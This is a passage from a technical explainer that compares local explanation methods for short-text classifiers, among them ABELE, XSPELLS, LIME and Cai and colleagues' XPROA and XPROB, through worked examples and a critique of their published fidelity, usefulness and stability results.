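| Generator | adversarial autoencoder, 4 to 16 numbers per image | denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE), 128 numbers per text |
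| Search | genetic | genetic |
| Filter | discriminator | none in XPROA's published procedure |
| Surrogate | decision tree on vectors | linear regression on words |
| Source of the exemplars | new random vectors that satisfy the tree's rules | sentences picked from the neighbourhood |
| Other output | saliency map | scores for words, including outside words |

This is a reasonable way to compare two searches, because any difference in the results should come from the search. The published ABELE is closer to XSPELLS in its choice of surrogate.

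In their 2021 paper, Cai and colleagues argue that a surrogate should work on latent numbers only if someone has investigated what those numbers represent. They dropped the tree for this reason, and a regression on words avoids the problem.

### How words come and go

The genetic algorithm alters only the numbers in a vector, so it cannot directly delete "very" or replace "bland". The words change when the decoder turns the altered vector back into text. At each position, the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the vector and the words already written. Suppose that after "the desserts were very", the decoder gives "bland" a probability of 0.60 and "good" 0.25 when it uses the original vector. With a slightly different vector, it might give "bland" 0.35 and "good" 0.45. If the decoder always outputs the most probable word, the sentence now ends in "good"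 instead of "bland".

Words disappear in the same way. If "bland" becomes more probable than "very" after "the desserts were", the decoder writes "bland" a word earlier and can end the sentence there. An early change can also alter everything that follows. If the first word changes from "the" to "they", "desserts" becomes an unlikely second word, and the decoder may write a sentence about something else.

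Unlike LIME's word deletions, which are known in advance, changing one number in the encoding has effects that nobody can predict: it may change any word in the decoded text, or none. In their 2024 paper, Cai and colleagues call these effects "unforeseeable", which is partly why they developed an explainer that edits words by explicit rules.

### Why the sentences become nearly identical

The text version tends to repeat the same few sentences, and the published explanation of the desserts review lists one sentence five times. Cai and colleagues predicted something like this in 2021, before they tested the method. They objected that the fitness function measures only similarity to the input and that the population might converge on the same or very similar solutions.

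The fitness function scores each vector separately, without accounting for how much it differs from the rest of the population. A hundred near-copies of a good vector therefore score as well as a hundred different good ones, and selection then makes more copies of the highest-scoring vectors.

Code for a later version of LORE from the Pisa research group KDD Lab, *Source code for lore_sa.neighgen.genetic*, gives an idea of how fast this can happen. Its selection step repeatedly draws three vectors at random and copies the best of them into the next generation. If 5% of the vectors in a population of size N share the top score, then without crossover or mutation their expected share after one round is

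1 − (1 − 0.05)³ ≈ 14%.

Further rounds raise it to about 37%, 75% and 98%. By then, crossover does little to restore variety, because it swaps numbers between parents that are already alike. Mutation creates new vectors, but most are further from the input and are dropped in the next selection.

The penalty for copying doesn't prevent this, since it applies only to exact copies. KDD Lab's current library drops the penalty, so an exact copy of the input gets the highest possible same-class score. That library is separate from ABELE's own code, and Cai and colleagues may have used different settings.

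Text makes the problem worse. A small change to a vector usually changes the decoded image slightly, because a pixel can become a little lighter or darker, but it changes a decoded sentence only if a different word becomes the most probable one. If the change lowers the probability of "bland" from 0.60 to 0.55, the decoder still writes "bland". A whole region of the latent space can therefore decode to the same sentence, and a population of distinct vectors can yield a single text. The same-class search moves toward the region around the input, where a good autoencoder is most likely to return the input text itself. The penalty for copying doesn't apply there, because it compares vectors, not decoded sentences.

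The other-class search also converges, but in a different place. It favours the nearest vectors with a different label, so the population can cluster around one crossing of the decision boundary and decode to one counter-exemplar. Cai and colleagues accept that the genetic search gets close to the boundary, but object that it loses variety on the way and is very slow.

A neighbourhood like this gives the surrogate little to learn from. Suppose it contains only "the desserts were very bland.", with a confidence of 0.99 in "negative", and "the desserts were very good.", with a confidence of 0.05. The regression can't score the words that both sentences share. It can't separate the effects of "good" and "bland" either, because one appears exactly when the other is absent. It can determine only that their scores should differ by 0.94. Scores of 0.47 for "bland" and −0.47 for "good" would fit,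 but so would 0.94 and 0. The surrogate reproduces both outputs perfectly in either case, so measuring its fidelity wouldn't expose the problem.

Some of the repetition comes from adapting ABELE to text. XPROA removes duplicate sentences before it settles on a neighbourhood, but the text version of ABELE evidently does not, since the same sentence can appear several times in one explanation. Removing duplicates would tidy the list of examples but not add variety. XPROA's procedure for choosing examples already favours sentences that differ from one another, so the repeats suggest the search found few alternatives.

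The original ABELE would be less likely to show the same sentence five times, because it draws new random vectors for its exemplars. But its tree would still learn its rules from the narrow population that the genetic search produced. Each vector has 128 numbers and the search explores only a small region, so many different rules could separate the two classes equally well there. New vectors that satisfy one of these rules might decode to sentences with little connection to the input.

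## XSPELLS: random sampling around the encoded text

Like the original ABELE, XSPELLS fits a decision tree to encoded neighbours of the input. But it finds them by random sampling instead of a genetic search, and it gives the user sentences and lists of frequent words. Lampridis and colleagues had in mind cases such as a social network removing a comment as hate speech, where the commenter has a right to know why.

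Lampridis, State and colleagues released the code for an extended version, *X-SPELLS-V2*, alongside a 2022 journal article. It replaces the original but uses the same basic procedure. The main additions are a way to choose more varied counter-exemplars and the option of a generator pretrained on Wikipedia.

### From one text to 200 neighbours

XSPELLS needs a VAE trained on the same kind of text as the input. For the 2020 experiments, Lampridis and colleagues trained one on 1,048 tweets from a hate speech dataset and another on 1,998 short film reviews. Each text entered the encoder as a grid with a row for every position in the text and a column for every word in the vocabulary. For the hate speech tweets, the grid had 33 rows and 5,368 columns, and the encoder compressed these 177,144 numbers to 500. They tried sizes from 100 to 2,500 and found 500 a good compromise between accurate reconstruction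 and a compact latent space.

With the settings used in those experiments, XSPELLS then explains a decision as follows.

1. It encodes the input text as a vector z.
2. It draws 600 distinct vectors at random from the latent space.
3. It keeps the 200 with the smallest Euclidean distance to z.
4. If one class makes up less than 40% of these, it adds artificial vectors to that class.
5. It decodes the vectors into texts and labels the texts with the black box.
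6. It fits a decision tree that predicts the labels from the vectors.
7. It uses the tree to choose five exemplars and five counter-exemplars.
8. It lists the five most frequent words in each group.

The paper doesn't name the distribution used in step 2. XSPELLS relies on VAE training to spread the encoded texts evenly over the latent space.

Step 4 balances the classes because a decision tree learns little from a neighbourhood where most examples belong to one class. XSPELLS does this with SMOTE, a standard technique that places new vectors on the lines between existing vectors of the smaller class. A point between two positive reviews may still decode to a negative one, but in the published order of steps, the black box labels the texts after they are decoded.

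### How the tree picks the sentences

As in LORE, the path from the top of the tree to the input's leaf gives a rule, but here each condition compares a latent number with a threshold. An invented rule for the desserts review might be that a text is negative if its 17th number is at most 0.4 and its 212th is above −0.2. XSPELLS could then sort five neighbours like this:

| Decoded sentence | Label | Satisfies the rule? | Distance from z | Use |
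|---|---|---|---|---|
| the desserts were bland. | negative | yes | 1.0 | exemplar |
| the soup was cold. | negative | no | 1.2 | none |
| the desserts were good. | positive | no | 1.4 | counter-exemplar |
| the cakes were dry. | negative | yes | 1.9 | exemplar |
| the pies were great. | positive | no | 2.3 | counter-exemplar |

XSPELLS uses as exemplars the sentences closest to the input that are in the same leaf and have the same label. The soup sentence is closer to the input than the cakes sentence, but it can't be an exemplar because it doesn't meet both conditions.

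Counter-exemplars must fail the rule and have a different label, and the 2020 version again takes the closest. The tree hardly affects this choice. Lampridis and colleagues used the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library, which keep splitting the data until every leaf contains only one label, if possible. Any neighbour with a different label is then outside the input's leaf and so fails the rule. XSPELLS would find the same counter-exemplars by sorting all the differently labelled neighbours by distance. ABELE's tree affects the choice more, because its counter-exemplars have to satisfy a specific counterfactual rule.

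The default settings also allow leaves with as few as one vector. If the input's leaf contains three neighbours, XSPELLS has only three candidates for its five exemplars, and they may not be the three most similar sentences.

The tree can also misclassify the input itself. XSPELLS then builds a new neighbourhood and a new tree, though this never happened in the developers' experiments.

### What the word frequencies mean

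Lampridis and colleagues hoped the lists of frequent words would highlight terms that distinguish one class from the other. The frequencies they printed are consistent with XSPELLS removing very common words such as "the" and dividing each remaining word's count by the total for its group.

Suppose XSPELLS returned these exemplars for the desserts review:

- the food was bland.
- the food was cold.
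- bland food and slow service.
- the desserts were dry.
- the food tasted old.

Removing "the", "was", "were" and "and" leaves 13 words. "Food" occurs four times and "bland" twice, so their frequencies are 4/13 ≈ 0.31 and 2/13 ≈ 0.15. The other seven words occur once each, so each has a frequency of 1/13 ≈ 0.08.

The counter-exemplars might be:

- the food was great.
- friendly staff and great food.
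- the desserts were good.
- we loved the food.
- fresh food.

If "we" also counts as a common word, 12 words remain. "Food" gets 4/12 ≈ 0.33 and "great" gets 2/12 ≈ 0.17. "Food" is therefore at the top of both lists, although it doesn't indicate whether a review is positive or negative. It is frequent because the generator learned from restaurant reviews.

Unlike an attribution, a frequency only counts how often a word occurs in a few selected sentences. The black box's labels determine which group a sentence belongs to, but XSPELLS never measures how changing a single word affects the black box's output. Cai and colleagues likewise object that the frequencies have no direct relation to the surrogate or to the sentiment.

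Comparing the lists helps a little. "Food" has nearly the same frequency in both, while "bland" occurs only among the exemplars. But "bland" appears just twice in five sentences, and another random draw could easily remove the difference.

The decisive word can also be missing from the list. If the five exemplars called the food cold, dry, stale, tasteless and awful, they would clearly show that the black box responds to criticism of the food. But "bland" wouldn't be in the list, and each of the five adjectives would count only once. The list is therefore less informative about an opinion when the exemplars express it in many different words.

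Both problems occurred in published explanations. When Cai and colleagues ran XSPELLS on the positive review "great food.", the top word was "food", with a frequency of 0.11, and "great" was not one of the two words they printed. LIME gave "great" a score of 0.70.

For another text, the title of a review of a French textbook, they printed "within", "num" (which stands for a number) and "days" as the most common words in the exemplars. Each had a frequency of 0.067, or 1 in 15, which means it occurred once. The three words tied with all the others and were simply the first three in the first exemplar, "within num days pin".

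The developers of a rival method chose these examples, but Lampridis and colleagues acknowledge a similar case of their own. A negative film review praised the camera work and then criticised the make-up. The top words in the exemplars were "bad", "attempt", "end", "sense" and "odd", and Lampridis and colleagues admitted that the words alone were "not very useful" here.

### Choosing more varied counter-exemplars

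The counter-exemplars closest to the input may all be nearly the same sentence. Lampridis and colleagues therefore treat the choice as an optimisation problem in the extended version. Write A for the set of candidates, meaning the neighbours that fail the rule and have a different label, and S for the subset shown to the user, which has at most five members. XSPELLS looks for the S that maximises

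h(S) = (number of candidates covered by S) − λ · (sum of the distances from z to the members of S)

Each member of S covers itself and the four candidates nearest to it. Two similar sentences cover mostly the same candidates, so including both adds little to the first term. The second term penalises distance from the input. The constant λ is 1/(2d₀), where d₀ is the distance from z to the closest candidate, so that candidate's penalty is always 0.5.

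With 80 candidates there are about 24 million possible sets of five, so XSPELLS uses a greedy algorithm that adds one sentence at a time. At each step, it adds the candidate with the largest value of

newly covered candidates − distance/d₀

The penalty here is twice the one in h because of the algorithm's guarantee. The algorithm stops after five sentences, or earlier if no remaining candidate has a positive value. The candidates below are invented, with d₀ = 1.

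| Candidate | Distance | Value in round 1 | Newly covered in round 2 | Value in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the desserts were good. | 1.0 | 5 − 1.0 = 4.0 | already chosen | |
| the desserts were very good. | 1.1 | 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 | 1 | 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 |
| friendly staff and quick service. | 1.5 | 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 | 5 | 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 |

The greedy algorithm picks the first dessert sentence and then the one about the staff, whereas choosing by distance alone would pick the two nearly identical dessert sentences. The greedy choice adds variety, but a reader who wants to know why the desserts review was negative may learn less from the staff sentence than from the second dessert sentence.

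The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that the more candidates S already covers, the fewer a new member can add. The usual greedy algorithm has a guarantee only if adding a member also never lowers the total, but the distance penalty can lower it. Doubling the penalty during selection restores a weaker guarantee. The chosen set's h is at least half the coverage of the best possible set, minus that set's full penalty. If the best set covered 20 candidates with a penalty of 3, its h would be 17, and the greedy set would score at least 7. Another algorithm guarantees 63% of the coverage, but the developers preferred the greedy algorithm because it is simpler.

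They also considered a more obvious objective, the average distance between the chosen sentences minus their average distance from the input, but it has no such guarantee. In a simulation with 100 random points, it tended to select points near the decision boundary that could be close to one another, while the coverage objective spread its selection quite evenly.

The extended version scored higher on h than selection by distance. Because the algorithm optimises h, this result shows that it works as intended, but not that users find the sentences more informative. In addition, h measures variety among the vectors, not among the decoded sentences.

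### A generator pretrained on Wikipedia

The pretrained generator is Optimus, a VAE that encodes texts with BERT and decodes them with GPT-2. Lampridis and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on each dataset and encoded each text as a vector of 768 numbers. Their published code covers only the VAEs they trained themselves, so to run XSPELLS with Optimus, users have to download the model and its scripts separately and insert the function that generates the neighbours.

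They turned to Optimus because their own VAE performed badly on texts outside its training data. They measured this with the average cosine distance between the TF-IDF values of a text and its reconstruction, where 1 means no words in common. When the VAE's training data included the texts to be explained, the distance was 0.26 on the hate speech tweets and 0.58 on the film reviews. With separate training texts, it rose to at least 0.95 on both. They report training on the texts to be explained as a best case and argue that it is realistic for developers who debug a classifier on a fixed set of texts.

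The 2020 paper describes separate training texts but reports errors of 0.26 and 0.59, almost the same as in the later best case. It is unclear why the first version did so much better with what looks like the same split.

Optimus didn't reduce the error, which was again 0.95 on both datasets. The developers attribute this to reconstructions that keep the meaning but change the words. That is plausible for a model pretrained on so much text, but a measure based on shared words can't confirm it.

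### Random draws in hundreds of dimensions

Lampridis and colleagues describe the number of draws as much larger than the number of neighbours kept, but in their experiments it was only three times as large. Such a small ratio would matter little with two latent dimensions, but with 500, even the closest draws are far from the input.

Suppose each of the 500 latent numbers follows a standard bell curve, which VAE training encourages, and the encoded input is a typical vector. A random draw is then about √(2 · 500) ≈ 31.6 from the input. Of 600 draws, the closest will be about 29 away and the 200th closest about 31.2, so keeping the closest third gives neighbours that are hardly closer than the rest. The centre of the space, a vector of zeros that represents no particular text, is only 22.4 from the input. With only two latent numbers, the closest draw would be about 0.1 away and a typical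 one about 2.

More draws barely help, since even a million would only bring the closest one to a distance of about 27. Real encoded texts won't follow the bell curve exactly, but in any space with hundreds of dimensions, random vectors tend to be about equally far from a given point.

This also weakens the distance penalty in the extended version. If the furthest candidate is only 8% further away than the closest, every candidate gets nearly the same penalty, and the selection depends almost entirely on coverage.

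Cai and colleagues call the neighbourhood produced by random sampling "spongy" and argue that it leaves the latent space underexplored. In an earlier comparison they ran, one black box wrongly classified "fries are n't worth coming back." as positive. The exemplars XSPELLS returned included "dave is excellent" and "it seems well they did". Neither mentions food or contains a negation, so they can't show why the classifier misclassified the sentence.

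The developers' examples also drift from the input. With Optimus, one exemplar for the question "What is money made of" was a question about the third-largest city in America. Other exemplars stay close to the input, such as "the hashbrowns were bland." for the desserts review. A user can recognise an irrelevant sentence, but the tree has already used all 200 neighbours, and the user sees at most ten of them.

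### Rules about numbers without names

As with ABELE, users can't interpret the tree's rules, and Cai and colleagues point out that XSPELLS can't derive word scores from them either. Working out what latent numbers represent is itself a research problem, partly because the effect of one number may depend on the other 499. Zhu (2024) describes a method that automatically interprets individual dimensions of a pretrained generative model. XSPELLS includes no such step, so its users can see which sentences the tree selected but not why.

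The rule may not reflect a real pattern. With 200 neighbours and 500 latent numbers, the tree has up to 199 × 500 = 99,500 possible first splits, and some of these will separate the labels fairly well by chance. The tree can then keep splitting until it reproduces the remaining labels. This makes high fidelity easy to achieve, and XSPELLS had almost perfect fidelity in its developers' tests and in later ones.

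### Why the developers prefer sentences

Lampridis and colleagues argue that LIME can explain a decision only with words from the input, whereas whole sentences can express the same thing in other words and show the context that would reverse the label. One of their examples is a review that called a film "eminently forgettable". LIME gave its largest score to "off", from the phrase "stave off doldrums", and "forgettable" wasn't among its top five words. The exemplars from XSPELLS included "this extremely unfunny movie in at 80min", and the counter-exemplars included "a story of musical and character and love".

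"Unfunny" is a better hint than "off" that the classifier responds to negative judgements, but it doesn't show that "forgettable" caused this decision. LIME's score for "off" may also be correct, since a random forest can rely on a word that looks irrelevant to people. XSPELLS's sentences give a better idea of which reviews the classifier treats as negative, while LIME's scores are more specific to the review being explained.

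The developers acknowledge that the quality of the sentences depends on the autoencoder, and that a better one could slow XSPELLS down. They would like to add logical rules to the explanations, but the rules would first have to be translated from latent numbers into statements about text, which they call a challenging task. They also suggest using a thesaurus or similar resources to improve the generated texts.

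XSPELLS is also limited to short texts. With the same vocabulary, a 500-word review would need a grid of about 2.7 million numbers, and the developers say that their VAEs don't scale to inputs and outputs of that size. Even if they did, the encoder would have to fit a whole page into the same 500 numbers as a tweet. The developers suggest replacing the grid with word embeddings, which represent each word by a short vector, but they haven't tested this. They tested XSPELLS only on two-class classifiers, because their datasets were too small to train good ones with more classes.

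Finally, the XSPELLS paper acknowledges that the method needs a study with human users. Its experiments used an automatic classifier in place of a person reading the exemplars, and the paper notes that automatic measures of explanations agree only moderately with human judgements.

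## The XSPELLS authors' tests against LIME

*Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars* (Lampridis, State and colleagues, 2022) claims that XSPELLS outperforms LIME in fidelity, usefulness, diversity and explanation quality, and is comparable to it in stability. Lampridis and colleagues made the same claims in their 2020 paper, except the one about diversity.

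### Datasets and black boxes

In 2020, Lampridis and colleagues compared XSPELLS with LIME on tweets labelled as hateful or neutral and short film reviews labelled as positive or negative. They trained two black boxes on each dataset, a random forest of 100 trees and a neural network with an LSTM layer, and set aside 350 tweets and 666 reviews to explain. The forest labelled 93% of the tweets and 67% of the reviews correctly, while the network labelled 85% of the tweets and 63% of the reviews correctly. Always answering "neutral" would have been right for 74% of the tweets, and guessing would have been right for half the reviews.

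Lampridis and colleagues report results for five datasets in their 2022 article, but its abstract and the description they published with their code mention only three.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Forest accuracy | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 5,593 | hate, neutral | 92% | 87% |
| Film reviews | 10,660 | negative, positive | 67% | 73% |
| YouTube comments | 1,778 | spam, not spam | 92% | 91% |
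| Political statements | 12,788 | fake news, real news | 61% | 59% |
| Questions | 5,891 | about an entity, other | 85% | 84% |

To save computing time, the XSPELLS authors calculated their measures on only 100 texts per dataset, or 98 for the YouTube comments in one set-up. They ran XSPELLS with two generators: their own VAE, trained on the same texts it helped explain, and the pretrained Optimus.

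### Fidelity

Lampridis and colleagues calculate the fidelity of XSPELLS in the usual way, as the share of neighbours on which the tree agrees with the black box.

The table shows the averages from both papers. The XSPELLS column gives the range over the two papers and both generators.

| Dataset | Black box | LIME, 2020 | LIME, 2022 | XSPELLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | forest | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.97–0.98 |
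| Tweets | network | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Film reviews | forest | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Film reviews | network | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| YouTube comments | forest | – | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| YouTube comments | network | – | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Political statements | forest | – | 0.41 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Political statements | network | – | 0.50 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Questions | forest | – | 0.52 | 0.97–0.99 |
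| Questions | network | – | 0.37 | 0.97–0.98 |

XSPELLS leads in every row, but the two methods were almost certainly tested on different texts. The formula covers the neighbours that XSPELLS generates, while Lampridis and colleagues describe LIME's surrogate as working on LIME's own random deletions. So XSPELLS's tree had to predict the labels of decoded sentences, and LIME's linear model the labels of fragments.

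The formula also tests the tree on the neighbours that trained it. The tree keeps splitting until it has memorised their labels, so its fidelity would be 1 even if the black box had labelled the sentences at random. LIME's surrogate can't memorise the labels, because it has only one coefficient per word and has to fit thousands of variants.

By this reasoning XSPELLS should have scored exactly 1, but it scored 0.97 to 0.99. The experiments may have differed from the formula, for example by holding back some neighbours for testing, but neither paper mentions this.

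LIME's scores are harder to explain. Its fidelity for the forest on film reviews fell from 0.89 to 0.40 between the two papers, although the forest had the same settings and accuracy. The smaller sample doesn't explain the drop, because with 100 texts and the reported standard deviation of 0.27, the standard error of the average is only about 0.03.

Several of the 2022 scores are also implausibly low for a measure of agreement. With two classes, a surrogate that always predicts the more common label agrees with the black box at least half the time. An average of 0.21 would mean that reversing the answers of LIME's surrogate would have made it agree with the black box 79% of the time.

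The scores would make more sense as values of R², the measure of fit that LIME's library returns, because an R² of 0.21 is poor but possible. This is a guess, since both papers give a formula for the tree but none for LIME. If this is right, the 2022 table compares two different quantities.

Testing both surrogates on the same new texts would be fairer, though the choice of texts could still favour one of them. LIME's surrogate has no coefficient for "hashbrowns" if the input is about desserts, and XSPELLS would have to encode LIME's fragments with a generator trained on whole sentences. The experiment shows that XSPELLS's tree reproduces the labels of its own neighbours very well, but not that it describes the black box better than LIME's surrogate does.

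### Usefulness and diversity

Lampridis and colleagues measured usefulness as the share of texts to which a nearest-neighbour classifier gave the same label as the black box. They picked n exemplars and n counter-exemplars at random from the output of XSPELLS, and the classifier gave the input text the label of the closest sentence, measured by cosine distance between TF-IDF vectors. Guidotti and colleagues used a similar classifier for ABELE's exemplars.

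For comparison, they gave the classifier n random training texts from each class. XSPELLS did clearly better on every dataset, especially when n was small, and needed only one or two sentences of each kind for good accuracy. The choice of generator made no significant difference.

This test didn't include LIME, because LIME produces no sentences to give to the classifier and Lampridis and colleagues didn't construct any substitutes. No measurement therefore supports the claim that XSPELLS is more useful than LIME.

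Random texts are also a weak baseline. For "the desserts were very bland.", XSPELLS might supply "the desserts were bland." as an exemplar and "the desserts were good." as a counter-exemplar. The exemplar shares the rare word "bland" with the input, so the classifier correctly labels the input "negative". Two random reviews might be about parking and a haircut and share only a few common words with the input, so the label would be close to a guess. The real reviews nearest to the input in each class would have been a stronger baseline.

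LIME's variants might pass the test too. In the earlier worked example, deleting "very" left the desserts review negative, while deleting "bland" lowered the confidence in "negative" to 0.40 and so changed the label. If the two examples were "the desserts were bland." and "the desserts were very", the classifier would again choose the one with "bland". Examples pass the test mainly by sharing distinctive words with the input, and fragments of the input do that just as well as complete sentences.

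It is also unclear whether a person would learn anything from the task, because someone who reads an explanation of a decision already knows the decision. It would be more informative to test whether the examples help people predict how the black box will label a different review.

The diversity result doesn't involve LIME either. It compares the h scores of XSPELLS's two ways of choosing counter-exemplars. The difference was significant on every dataset with both generators. Lampridis and colleagues add that the two ways performed about equally in usefulness and stability, but give no figures for this.

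### Stability

An explainer is stable if similar texts get similar explanations. Lampridis and colleagues measured this with what they call a coherence index. Write x for the input text, x₁ for the closest other text in the set to be explained and x₁₀ for the tenth closest. The index is

C = [D(x, x₁₀) / d(x, x₁₀)] / [D(x, x₁) / d(x, x₁)]

Here d is the cosine distance between the TF-IDF values of two texts, and D is the Jaccard distance between their explanations, which is the share of distinct words across the two explanations that appear in only one of them. For LIME, an explanation is the ten words with the largest scores. For XSPELLS, it is the five most frequent words in the exemplars and the five most frequent in the counter-exemplars. The index is 1 if the explanations differ in proportion to the texts, and values closer to 1 are better.

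In 2020 LIME and XSPELLS each came closer to 1 in two of the four comparisons. The only statistically significant difference was for the forest on film reviews, where LIME did better, scoring 1.05 to XSPELLS's 1.15.

LIME did better in 2022. Each cell below gives the average for the forest and then for the network.

| Dataset | LIME | XSPELLS, own VAE | XSPELLS, Optimus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 1.06, 1.06 | 1.14, 1.12 | 1.13, 1.14 |
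| Film reviews | 1.07, 1.07 | 1.10, 1.11 | 1.09, 1.09 |
| YouTube comments | 1.14, 1.17 | 1.33, 1.33 | 1.19, 1.16 |
| Political statements | 1.08, 1.05 | 1.12, 1.10 | 1.09, 1.10 |
| Questions | 1.10, 1.11 | 1.24, 1.26 | 1.20, 1.23 |

LIME was closer to 1 in 19 of the 20 comparisons, and 13 of the 20 differences were statistically significant. Lampridis and colleagues call XSPELLS slightly worse in the body of the article but still "comparable" in the abstract. They present the loss as a trade-off for more diverse exemplars.

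This test favours LIME, as they partly acknowledge. LIME takes its words from the input text, so texts that share words tend to get explanations that share words. The effect is strongest for the questions, the shortest texts, which average about nine words, so a list of ten usually includes every word. "What is money made of" and "what is paper made of" share four of their six distinct words, so D is 2/6 ≈ 0.33 whatever scores LIME gives them. The black box then has no influence on D, which may be why LIME's index for questions was almost the same for the forest and the network. The lists from XSPELLS depend on random draws and on the decoder, so they can differ in many more ways.

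The index has weaknesses even for a single method. If an explainer returned completely unrelated words for every text, D would always be 1. With x₁ at distance 0.80 and x₁₀ at 0.90, its score would be C = 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89, which is as close to 1 as the XSPELLS score for the network on film reviews. Averaging can also hide large errors, because scores of 0.5 and 1.5 average to a perfect 1. XSPELLS with its own VAE had standard deviations of about 0.5 for YouTube comments.

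So the index gives little support to the claim that the two methods are equally stable, and it doesn't establish that LIME is more stable. It also doesn't cover repeated runs on the same text, which matter because both methods rely on random sampling.

### Quality judged from examples

Lampridis and colleagues themselves judged the quality of the explanations, from four texts in 2020 and five in 2022. One of their examples reveals a fault in LIME. LIME's surrogate classified the film review that praised the camera work and criticised the make-up as positive, although the forest classified it as negative. LIME gave its largest score to "work". A surrogate that disagrees with the forest about the input text can't be a good explanation of the decision, and XSPELLS would have discarded a tree that made this mistake.

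The other examples are less one-sided. For the spam comment "Check out this video on youtube", LIME attributed the forest's decision mainly to "check" (0.39) and "out" (0.31), which is probably the phrase that mattered, and gave the other words scores near zero. XSPELLS returned exemplars such as "please suscribe i am bored of 5 subscribers", which show another kind of comment that the forest treats as spam. In 2022, Lampridis and colleagues themselves judged that LIME had correctly explained four of the five texts, all except the political statement. For that statement, they also found that the top words from XSPELLS with its own VAE didn't contrast well.

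Some of the XSPELLS examples may explain the wrong label. According to the article, the forest misclassified the YouTube comment when XSPELLS used Optimus but classified it correctly when XSPELLS used the other VAE. The film review and the question show similar discrepancies. A black box's label for a text can't depend on which autoencoder the explainer uses. Either the researchers trained separate black boxes for the two set-ups, which they don't mention, or the labels are for the reconstructed texts.

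The second possibility fits the article's formula, which divides the neighbours into two classes by comparing their labels with the reconstruction's label. This matters only if the reconstruction is inaccurate, but Optimus reproduced so few of the original words that its version of a spam comment might no longer be spam. XSPELLS would then explain a decision about a text that the user never submitted.

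The black boxes' low accuracy makes it even harder to judge explanations by reading them. A random forest that mislabels a third of film reviews may well rely on irrelevant words. If it does, an explanation that makes sense to a person could be less accurate than one that looks odd.

### The words the black box used

None of these experiments measures whether the words in an explanation influenced the black box. Fidelity concerns labels, the usefulness test uses whole sentences, and the coherence index compares lists of words without measuring whether the words are right. Lampridis and colleagues could have repeated Ribeiro and colleagues' test on classifiers restricted to a few known words. They could also have deleted the top words from the input text and recorded how much the black box's confidence fell.

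A deletion test would be hard to apply to XSPELLS, though. In the spam example, the most frequent words in its exemplars for the forest were "please", "suscribe", "subscribe", "bored" and "5". None of them occurs in the comment, so there would be nothing to delete.

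## All three compared on product and restaurant reviews

Cai and colleagues edited each text as its explanation suggested and recorded how far the black box's confidence fell, a kind of test that the XSPELLS experiments lacked. Their 2021 paper compared LIME and XSPELLS this way, and their 2023 and 2024 papers added ABELE. Each paper also presented an explainer of their own, with the existing methods it tested as baselines.

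### XPROA and XPROB

Like ABELE and XSPELLS, XPROA (called XPROAX in the 2021 and 2024 papers) encodes the input text, but it starts its search from real texts of the other class. With Cai and colleagues' 2023 settings, it would look for neighbours of "the desserts were very bland." as follows.

1. From a collection of 20,000 real reviews, it takes the 20 positive ones whose vectors are closest to the input's. These are the landmarks.
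2. It picks two landmarks at random and decodes points at regular intervals on the line between their vectors.
3. From each of these points that the black box labels positive, it draws a second line to the input's vector and decodes points along that line too. The resulting texts are candidates for the neighbourhood.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 twenty times. The closest positive text from each repetition becomes a landmark for the next round.
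5. It stops when further rounds find no closer positive texts, or when it reaches a limit. It then removes duplicates and keeps the nearest texts of each class, up to 400 in total.

Each line in step 3 runs from a positive text to the negative input, so if the generator reconstructs the input properly, the label has to change somewhere along the line. The neighbourhood therefore includes texts from both sides of the decision boundary. The lines between landmarks add variety to the neighbourhood.

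XPROB doesn't use a generator at all. Cai and colleagues object that a generator is itself a black box, possibly a more complicated one than the classifier. XPROB instead edits real reviews of the other class, one word at a time, until they resemble the input. It begins with the 80 that are closest to the input by the cosine distance between their TF-IDF values. It then takes a word w from the input and looks for the best place to put it, either between two words of the review or in place of one or more of them. Apart from a constant factor, the score of each option is

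P(w | word before) · P(w | word after) / eʳ

Here r is the number of words that w would replace. XPROB calculates P(w | word before) from the 20,000 reviews, as the share of reviews containing the word before that have w directly after it. P(w | word after) is the corresponding share for the following word.

Suppose XPROB is putting "bland" into "the soup was great." In the collection, "bland" follows "was" in 1% of the reviews that contain "was", and it precedes a full stop in 0.2% of the reviews that contain one. Replacing "great" with "bland" therefore scores 0.01 · 0.002 / e ≈ 0.0000074. Inserting "bland" between "was" and "great" scores about 0.0000005, because no review contains "bland great" and XPROB uses a minimum share of 1/20,001 instead of zero. XPROB chooses the replacement, which has the higher score, and produces "the soup was bland." In the next round, it can put another word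 from the input into this sentence.

Users can follow each of these edits, but XPROB looks at only one word on either side, so the sentences often come out wrong. Its neighbours of the desserts review included "the were very excellent desserts." and "were the very bland: desserts". Cai and colleagues acknowledge that giving up the generator makes the texts less valid. XPROB's neighbours are hardly more natural than LIME's fragments, even though unnatural neighbours were one of the main complaints against LIME.

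### Data, classifiers and generator

The texts were Yelp restaurant reviews of at most 16 words and the titles of Amazon product reviews. Both sets of texts average between eight and nine words. Each text is positive or negative, and the Amazon data has no three-star reviews. For each dataset, Cai and colleagues trained the classifiers on 20,000 texts and set aside 4,000 for testing.

| Classifier | Accuracy on Yelp | Accuracy on Amazon | Used in |
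|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 400 trees | 91% | 77% | 2021, 2023 |
| LSTM | 95% | 78% | 2021, 2023, 2024 |
| BERT | 98% | 85% | 2024 |

Some of the Amazon titles seem to have lost the letters "rt" during processing. The published examples include "excellent sta for beginning french students" and the generated sentence "not woh the price". An explanation may therefore highlight something that isn't a real word.

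In 2023 and 2024, XPROA, ABELE and XSPELLS all used the same DAAE, trained on another 200,000 texts from each source. Differences between their results should therefore come from the explainers. Using the DAAE probably helped XSPELLS, since XPROA did much worse when Cai and colleagues gave it a VAE. They also tried several settings for XPROA and XPROB but don't report the settings they used for LIME or XSPELLS.

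The 2024 results are only partly new. The LSTM scores and standard deviations for LIME, ABELE and XPROA are identical to those from 2023, so they probably come from the same runs. The BERT results and the timings are new, XPROB has been revised, and XSPELLS scores lower than in 2023 on the Amazon titles with the LSTM.

### Five explanations of one review

The 2024 explanations of "the desserts were very bland." show the differences between the methods well. The table gives a selection of the sentences.

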